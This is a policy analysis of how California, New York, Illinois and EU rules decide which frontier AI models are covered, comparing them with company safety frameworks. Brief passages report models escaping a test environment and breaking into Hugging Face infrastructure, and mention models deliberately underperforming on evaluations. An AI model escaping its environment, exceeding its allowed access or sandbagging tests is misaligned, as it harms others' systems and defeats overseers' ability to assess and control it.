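The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate a model by the cost and computation behind it or by its "actual risks". He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had made the same point in April.

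Taken alone, that passage could support capability thresholds. A small model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would cross such a threshold, however little it cost to train. Newsom also faulted the bill for lacking an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

In his veto message, Newsom said the bill should have considered deployment in high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data, all of which concern how people use a system. He objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, and he pointed with approval to more than a dozen bills he had just signed on specific, known risks. On balance, the message favored regulating uses. TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, similarly saw the choice as one between requiring safe development of the most capable models and restricting what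 people do with them afterward.

Focusing on how a model is used is poorly suited to the harms in SB 1047. Someone seeking help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, which is not a high-risk setting by any usual definition. Someone who steals a model's weights can ignore the developer's limits on its use. Anthropic's safety levels exist largely because of these two cases, and the danger in both depends on what the model can do.

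Two provisions in earlier drafts would have partly addressed Newsom's complaints. The similar-performance clause would have covered cheaper models that matched the large ones, and the limited duty exemption would have eased the requirements on harmless large models. Neither would have covered a small model that was good at biology but mediocre at everything else, and Wiener did not adopt the lower threshold that Biden's order had set for biological models. By removing both provisions, the legislature made the bill easier to apply but more vulnerable to Newsom's objection.

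Newsom did not reject the bill's requirement for safety protocols, the part that most resembled the companies' frameworks. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

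## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws borrow, and what triggers them?

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match in early 2026, and Illinois followed that July with SB 315. All three laws require these developers to describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which is the central idea in Anthropic's safety levels. Whether a developer is covered depends on how much computation it used and how much money it makes, not on what its models can do.

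### Who owes what

The enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition also includes developers who intend to use that much computation, so a company can tell whether the law covers it before there is a model to test.

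SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large technology company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short "transparency report" with each new model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, none of which concerns danger. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or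 retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Its transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

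SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law therefore uses capability to describe the harm, but not to determine coverage.

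New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and impose nearly the same duties. The laws differ mainly in their dates and enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Large developers need a framework from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
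| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Large developers file a disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

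The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, except for the fines, which come from a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

By the time Illinois acted, few legislators opposed this kind of law. LegiScan's bill record, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them.

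### What came from the companies

California's SB 53 borrows most clearly in two of the ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. The first is "defining and assessing thresholds" used to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the second is "applying mitigations" based on the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all follow this sequence. Under SB 53, a framework may also include "multiple-tiered thresholds", the closest the law comes to a series of safety levels.

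Several of the other subjects also have counterparts in the companies' schemes. A developer must describe how it checks that its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, which is similar to the check Anthropic's executives make. It must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and when it revises the framework.

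California's legislators named developers' safety frameworks as their source in SB 53, which is stronger evidence of influence than resemblance alone. One of the law's opening findings is that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislature made the practice compulsory because it found that not all developers were reporting consistently enough.

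The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added capability thresholds to the bill in July 2025, citing two examples from the report of Newsom's working group on frontier AI. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The committee called such thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers and argued that a bill that covered only testing procedures would miss them. It also hoped outside experts would check developers' reports by testing models against the published thresholds.

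This is documented evidence that the companies' frameworks influenced the statute through the working group. The committee's examples of capability thresholds came from Google and OpenAI, and it cited Anthropic for a revenue threshold, so the influence did not come mainly from Anthropic.

New York and Illinois borrowed mostly from California, which had borrowed from the companies, so their laws add little independent evidence that the companies influenced lawmakers. Both laws list the same ten subjects as California's, in the same order and almost the same words. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York also repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act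 as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

### What the laws leave to the developer

None of the three laws sets a capability threshold or specifies which safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. They refer instead to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Two companies could both comply even if one set its threshold for biological weapons at meaningful help to a novice and the other set it at outperforming a specialist. Tiered thresholds are optional, so a framework with a single threshold for each danger would be enough.

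Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards even though the result of the model's bioweapons trial was within the company's own limit. SB 53 would require Anthropic to describe how it sets and assesses such limits and to publish a summary of the result, but the law would not require stricter safeguards, whatever the result.

The laws let the developer decide whether to release a model, even if it crosses a threshold and lacks adequate safeguards. They require only that the developer review its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The earlier SB 1047 would have barred release where an unreasonable risk remained.

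The laws add a penalty for breaking the developer's own safety commitments. California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and New York's can do the same. If a developer promises in its framework to pause at some threshold, pausing becomes a legal duty, which it was not under the voluntary schemes. California's maximum fine of $1 million is modest, at about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could owe it.

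The developer can also write exceptions into its framework. The list of required subjects would not rule out one like the exception in Anthropic's older policy for competition from less careful rivals. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the penalty gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

Illinois partly addresses the problem of a company judging itself. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the act's requirements, including the requirement that the developer comply with its own framework. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor could therefore find that executives had ignored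 their own threshold, but the audit does not cover whether that threshold was too high.

### How SB 53 changed in the Assembly

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A covered developer had to describe its tests and safeguards but did not have to state any thresholds. The bill also defined "dangerous capability", listing abilities such as expert-level help with weapons and evading human control.

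At the committee's hearing on July 16, Wiener agreed to amendments that brought the bill much closer to a safety-level scheme. A developer would have to publish its thresholds, explain how it would tell whether a model had reached them, and state "the actions the large developer will take if each threshold is attained". Each transparency report would disclose whether the model had crossed a threshold and what the developer had done in response.

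The amendments also classified the first crossing of a threshold as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 15 days. OpenAI would have had to notify the state when it confirmed in 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The government would have received warnings based on capability, but only from developers that met the compute test.

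The same amendments narrowed the bill's coverage by adding a revenue floor of $100 million, a figure for which the committee cited Anthropic. The committee presented the floor as a response to the working group's doubts about relying on compute alone. The floor is an odd response because it doesn't cover any dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. It only exempts some developers who meet that threshold. The committee's other reason, sparing startups the burden, fits the change much better.

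Wiener amended the bill again on September 5. Six days later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and explained that they were meant to address the concerns of opponents. It did not say which opponent had asked for what. Several of them changed who or what the bill covered:

- The revenue floor rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Models below the compute line dropped out. In July, the bill had applied to all the general-purpose models of a covered developer, though the developer could leave out those it considered harmless if it explained how.
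- The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the bill covered.

The duties became looser too. Instead of stating the actions that would follow each threshold, developers would have to describe an approach to "applying mitigations". Crossing a threshold no longer counted as an incident. The committee also noted that the bill no longer required independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and that the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

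One September change extended duties to smaller developers. Under the July amendments, a developer with revenue below the floor owed nothing, however much computation it used. The September version created a lower tier that required basic reports and incident reporting from all frontier developers. Only these lighter duties applied to a company with $200 million in revenue, which would have owed the full duties under the July amendments, and to one with $20 million, which would have owed none.

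### The review of definitions

The power that the attorney general lost could have changed the kind of trigger as well as the number. From 2027, the attorney general would have had to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and the committee expected that the new definition might use model capabilities. Developers with few resources, or well behind the frontier, would have stayed outside the definition unless the legislature voted to include them. If the attorney general found that such developers might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, he or she would have had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal.

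SB 53 as enacted replaces this power with a requirement that the California Department of Technology assess every year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are still accurate, and send its recommendations to the legislature. The definitions change only if the legislature passes a new law. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's list of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

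The department may recommend a capability test, as the committee pointed out in September, but its instructions make that unlikely. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations meets the first two criteria well and the third tolerably, while a test of what a finished model can do fails the first. The department must also consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers.

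The California Department of Technology's review is meant to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier and at rich companies. Its web page on the task, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the statutory aim that "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". A cheap model that turned out to be dangerous would fit neither aim. The legislature anticipated this case, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

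Commentators differ on the purpose of the review. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats it as a way to keep the law from covering more and more developers as large training runs become common. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from a libertarian think tank, argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition to reflect the growing capabilities of new firms. The first concern would tend to raise the compute threshold, while the second could lower or replace it.

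The other two states have weaker versions of this review. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act. It can also make rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the statute sets the compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois's emergency management agency must produce a similar report by January 1, 2029, and every year after that.

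### The tests New York gave up

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The act's original tests differed from SB 53's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The final version of SB 1047 used the same two tests. The RAISE Act's duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models.

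The June bill also had a test for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can pass on much of the stronger model's ability with a small fraction of the computation, so a test based only on compute is likely to miss the new model. Under the bill, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost of making it exceeded $5 million. This test still measured an input, but it accounted for capabilities that a distilled model's own training budget does not reflect.

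The rule would have required a large company that distilled its own frontier model to treat the smaller model as a frontier model too. But a developer that spent $10 million distilling someone else's model would have had no obligations if it had spent less than $100 million in total.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass the following year. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, she signed those amendments on March 27, 2026. They repealed the original text and substituted California's definitions. They replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test and dropped the distillation test, so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million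 to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

### Three developers

Suppose a large company with $4 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a startup with $40 million in revenue trains one with 2 × 10²⁶. An efficient rival with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and finds in its own tests that the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. All three companies operate in California, New York and Illinois, and none has trained any other large model.

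A large company has all of the laws' duties: it must publish a framework with its thresholds, follow it, summarize its risk assessments and report incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to pay for an audit. These duties apply even if the company's tests show that the model is harmless, because none of the laws has an exemption like the one in the early drafts of SB 1047.

The startup must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents. It does not have to set a threshold, write a framework or test its model for dangerous abilities. If it ran such tests and got an alarming result, it could not lie about the risk, but it would not have to publish the result. Even its light duties are hard to enforce with fines in California and New York, because the penalties there for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers.

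New York's original bill would have imposed the full duties on the startup, because its model would have cost $140 million to train at the rough 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations. Replacing the cost test with a revenue test therefore helped companies that raise a lot of money from investors before they sell much. Under the revenue test, the full duties would apply if a technology giant took control of the startup, because the giant's revenue would count.

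The efficient rival has no duties under any of the three laws. Its $2 billion in revenue is irrelevant because a company must be a frontier developer before it can count as a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to publish its test results, report them to a state agency or add any safeguards. If it trained the same model with a little more than another 4 × 10²⁵ operations, it would exceed the compute threshold and have the full duties, even if the extra training made the model safer.

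SB 53 would add little protection if the large company built the dangerous model alongside its bigger one. The law requires a framework only for "frontier models", so the company could leave the smaller model out. The July version would have included it unless the company judged it harmless. The enacted law's whistleblower section does cover "foundation models" of any size, so a safety employee at the large company who reported a serious danger from the smaller model would have legal protection. An employee of the efficient rival who reported the same danger from an identical model would not be protected under SB 53.

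## When does the EU AI Act treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk?

The efficient rival that has no duties in California, New York or Illinois would have heavy duties in the European Union. Its model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the company offered the model in Europe, the AI Act would presume that it posed a systemic risk, whatever the company's revenue. A model trained with less computation can also be classified as a systemic risk, because the EU's legal test is what a model can do.

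The Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. In the lower tier, a provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers in the upper tier must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks.

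In July 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines that set a compute threshold for the lower tier as well. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally belongs in that tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the upper tier's threshold, and it can generate text, audio, images or video.

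### Capability as the test, compute as the presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the Act's current wording as of July 27, 2026. A model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The figure of 10²⁵ appears only in the article's next paragraph, as a reason to presume high-impact capabilities.

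High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, also gives this definition, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the recital in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. Because the standard is relative, a model can drop out of the leading group when its rivals improve, without becoming any less dangerous. By contrast, whether a model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold does not depend on what other companies have built.

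Recital 111 describes training computation as one of several approximations for capability and calls the threshold "initial". It includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data in the total, along with the main training run.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that exceeding the EU threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be placed in the upper tier. Under the interim conditions in Biden's executive order, exceeding the order's threshold was both sufficient and necessary. The EU's approach is closer to the similar-performance clause in the early drafts of SB 1047.

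### A model above the threshold

A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the Commission even if its methods were inefficient and the model is well behind the leading models on standard benchmarks. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the company two weeks from when the model meets the test for systemic risk, or from when the company learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so the company may learn this before training has finished.

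When it notifies the Commission, the company can argue that the model should "exceptionally" stay out of the upper tier because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated. The company bears the burden of proof, as developers did under SB 1047's limited duty exemption, but in the EU a regulator makes the initial decision instead of the developer.

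Read strictly, Article 52 seems to require a provider to concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and then argue that it poses no systemic risk. But under the July 2025 guidelines, a provider may contest the classification based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model without those capabilities therefore cannot pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

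The company in this example has a good case that its model falls outside the definition, because the model does not match the most advanced ones. But if the company notifies the Commission before training ends, it has no finished model to test and can offer only forecasts. California's Chamber of Commerce complained about a similar problem with SB 1047, and the complaint is stronger here because Article 52 provides for these arguments only "with its notification".

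Poor benchmark scores might also not settle whether a model poses a systemic risk, because a model that is mediocre at most tasks could still be unusually helpful to someone planning a biological attack. An evaluator applying Anthropic's policy would test for that directly, but the Commission would have to decide whether a model that lags in general but is dangerous in one field belongs in a category defined by the general capabilities of the most advanced models.

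If the Commission rejects the arguments, Article 52 gives the company no express right to try again later. The article provides for reassessment every six months only for models that the Commission designated by its own decision. A model classified through the compute presumption could fall years behind the frontier and remain in the tier unless the Commission agreed to reopen the case or raised the threshold.

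### A model below the threshold

Suppose a model's main training run used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating synthetic data used another 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 8 × 10²⁴ is just under the threshold, though it would have been over if the synthetic data had taken 5 × 10²⁴. The model still performs as well as the best models on long tasks that require software tools, and 12,000 European businesses have registered to use it.

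A provider may have to notify the Commission even if its model falls below the compute threshold. Article 52 ties this duty to high-impact capabilities, so a provider whose own tests show that its model matches the most advanced models cannot cite the compute figure as a reason not to notify. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it learns of it. The Commission can also act on a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that advises it.

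For a designation, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation, or a stand-in such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
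- its reach among businesses;
- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria would count against designating this model, since they mostly measure the same modest inputs. The fifth counts strongly in favor, since the European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The sixth also favors designation, because Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

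That presumption covers only one criterion. The Commission still has to make an overall assessment. Annex XIII assigns no weights to the criteria and sets no passing score on any benchmark. The Commission can therefore identify a dangerous model that a fixed number would miss, but a provider just below the threshold cannot easily predict the outcome. If its model is designated, the provider can ask for reassessment after six months, giving detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation.

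Counting users has no equivalent in Anthropic's safety levels or in the three state laws. It makes some sense for harms that grow as more people use a model, such as manipulation, but it is less useful for weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

The designation power partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one. But the power applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a program that just designs proteins, however dangerous those designs were.

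### The compromise of 2023

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. In autumn 2023, Spain, which held the Council's presidency, proposed a tiered scheme with extra duties for the most capable foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and argued for codes of conduct instead.

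In December, negotiators agreed that providers of all general-purpose models would have some binding duties, and that providers of models with systemic risk would have more. The three governments did not get a regime of voluntary codes, but providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The compromise also lets the Commission amend the compute threshold without a new law, unlike the California agency that reviews SB 53's definitions, which cannot amend them itself.

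Company safety levels may have influenced this outcome. Anthropic's first policy and the Bletchley summit both came shortly before the final deal. But the text of Article 51 offers little support for this. It names no dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, has no levels above the first, and measures a model against its competitors. Its compute threshold is closer to Biden's executive order, although the EU chose a figure ten times lower. A convincing case for the companies' influence would need testimony or drafts from the negotiators. Whether the companies influenced the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote later, is a separate question.

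### Whether to move the threshold

When negotiators chose the 10²⁵ threshold, it was close to the training compute of the largest models. Frontier training runs now use well above that amount, so the presumption increasingly covers models that are not among the most advanced. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

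In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising it, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52 already contains one, so presumably they wanted something more workable. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, and the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 keeps the threshold at 10²⁵.

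The Act gives the Commission reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Article 51 instructs it to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are an argument for a lower threshold, as Anderljung and colleagues recognized. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which now take far more computation to train than in 2023, and that is an argument for a higher threshold. The right direction depends on whether the upper tier is for models above a fixed level of danger or for the most advanced models at the time. The definition supports the latter, while the harms the Act is concerned with support a fixed level.

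A higher threshold would also shift work to the Commission. The Commission would receive fewer notifications from providers of unremarkable models, but it would have to find and designate any efficient model that was dangerous despite falling below the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to comply since August 2, 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first tool of choice, and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

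The AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 providers received them, according to the German trade report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Most had not yet been in informal contact with the office. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in these dealings, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

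On September 11, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the large company with $4 billion in revenue, that would be up to $120 million, compared with $1 million in California. Cornelißen explains that the Commission can also fine a provider for giving it false or incomplete information or refusing it access to a model.

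That penalty matters for classification because the Commission depends heavily on what providers report about their own models. In November, several advocacy groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computation and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A FLOP count is simple in principle, but a regulator that cannot inspect the training records has to rely on the provider's figure. The letter also called on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these measures. The steps reported so far have concerned compliance and incidents, and none required the Commission to rule on a rebuttal or designate a model below the threshold.

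Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. It does not require the Commission to publish a provider's arguments against classification or the reasons for accepting them, so if a rebuttal succeeds, outsiders might see only that the model is not on the list.

The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in the Act that changing the threshold would not close. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that it is therefore unclear how the law applies to the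 break-in. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the Commission of a model it is still training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is clearer about models in training, because the safeguards for its Critical threshold apply during development.

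## How does the EU Code of Practice use capability tiers?

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties for models with systemic risk, but it does not link capabilities to safeguards or specify when a provider must hold a model back. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills that gap. Providers that sign its Safety and Security chapter, released in July 2025, agree to divide the main risks into tiers based on what their models can do, and to decide in advance which safeguards each tier needs. Anthropic's safety levels have the same basic design, but under the Code a regulator also reads the provider's documentation.

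### From the framework to the decision

The Code's final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider that signs to begin by writing a safety framework. The provider must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The provider must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

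Next the provider identifies the risks, which always include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider adds any others it finds by reviewing dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

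The analysis combines tests of the model with outside information, such as records of past incidents. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either with a number or with a word such as "moderate".

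The provider then compares the results with its tiers. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and start the assessment again. The provider must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, justifying the decision and describing the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

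Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points that it sets itself, based for example on time, training compute or the number of people with access. Anthropic's policy also uses compute to help schedule tests.

### What counts as a tier

A provider must define the tiers "in terms of model capabilities", though it may add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's behavioral tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached.

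The third requirement means that a provider must always have a tier above those its models have reached. Anthropic promised early on to define ASL-4 before it was needed, and the Code turns that kind of promise into a lasting obligation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold above Critical, which Astra has reached for cybersecurity. To follow the Code with that model, OpenAI needs to define a higher cybersecurity tier in whichever document it uses for compliance.

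The provider must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the provider has to explain its assumptions. The estimate gives the AI Office some warning and the provider a reason to prepare safeguards before it needs them.

When the provider judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or the safeguards fail. Anthropic's bioweapons trial of Claude Opus 4 shows why a margin is needed, since the result was within the company's limit but the range of uncertainty around it went past that limit. A signatory with such a result would have to explain to the AI Office how its margin allowed for an error of that size.

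For most risks, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four listed risks. This requirement is hard to meet for manipulation, because a model's power to distort people's beliefs is much harder to measure than its ability to find flaws in software.

The Code also uses capability to reduce duties. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the provider sees no new route to harm. The provider can then skip the outside evaluation for that risk. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 had a similar exemption. One weakness of the EU version is that a model can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, if it was on the market before July 2025 and its maker understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

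### The Code beside Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force when the Commission released the Code. The two documents compare as follows.

| | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | The Code's final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Capability thresholds | Measurable tiers defined by capability |
| Risks that need a threshold | CBRN weapons and automated AI research; cyberattack only on a watch list | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation, and any others identified |
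| Room for error | Staff must show the model is well below the threshold | Safety margin for changes in the model, weak tests and failing safeguards |
| If safeguards fall short | Use a stopgap, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, then reassess |
| Attackers covered by security | Criminals, terrorists and corporate spies; no sophisticated insiders | Outside groups other than states, plus insiders |
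| Outside experts | May comment | Must test the model, with exceptions |
| Who makes the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The provider, which reports to the AI Office |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | Anthropic | The provider |

The Code's order of steps largely follows Anthropic's policy, as does the principle that a company must show a model is safe enough before going ahead. The Code's additions matter most where company frameworks had left gaps. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, points out that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and that Meta's framework left out loss of control. METR says that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasize risks in particular domains and not only catastrophic risks. By naming four risks, the Code gives every signatory the same minimum list.

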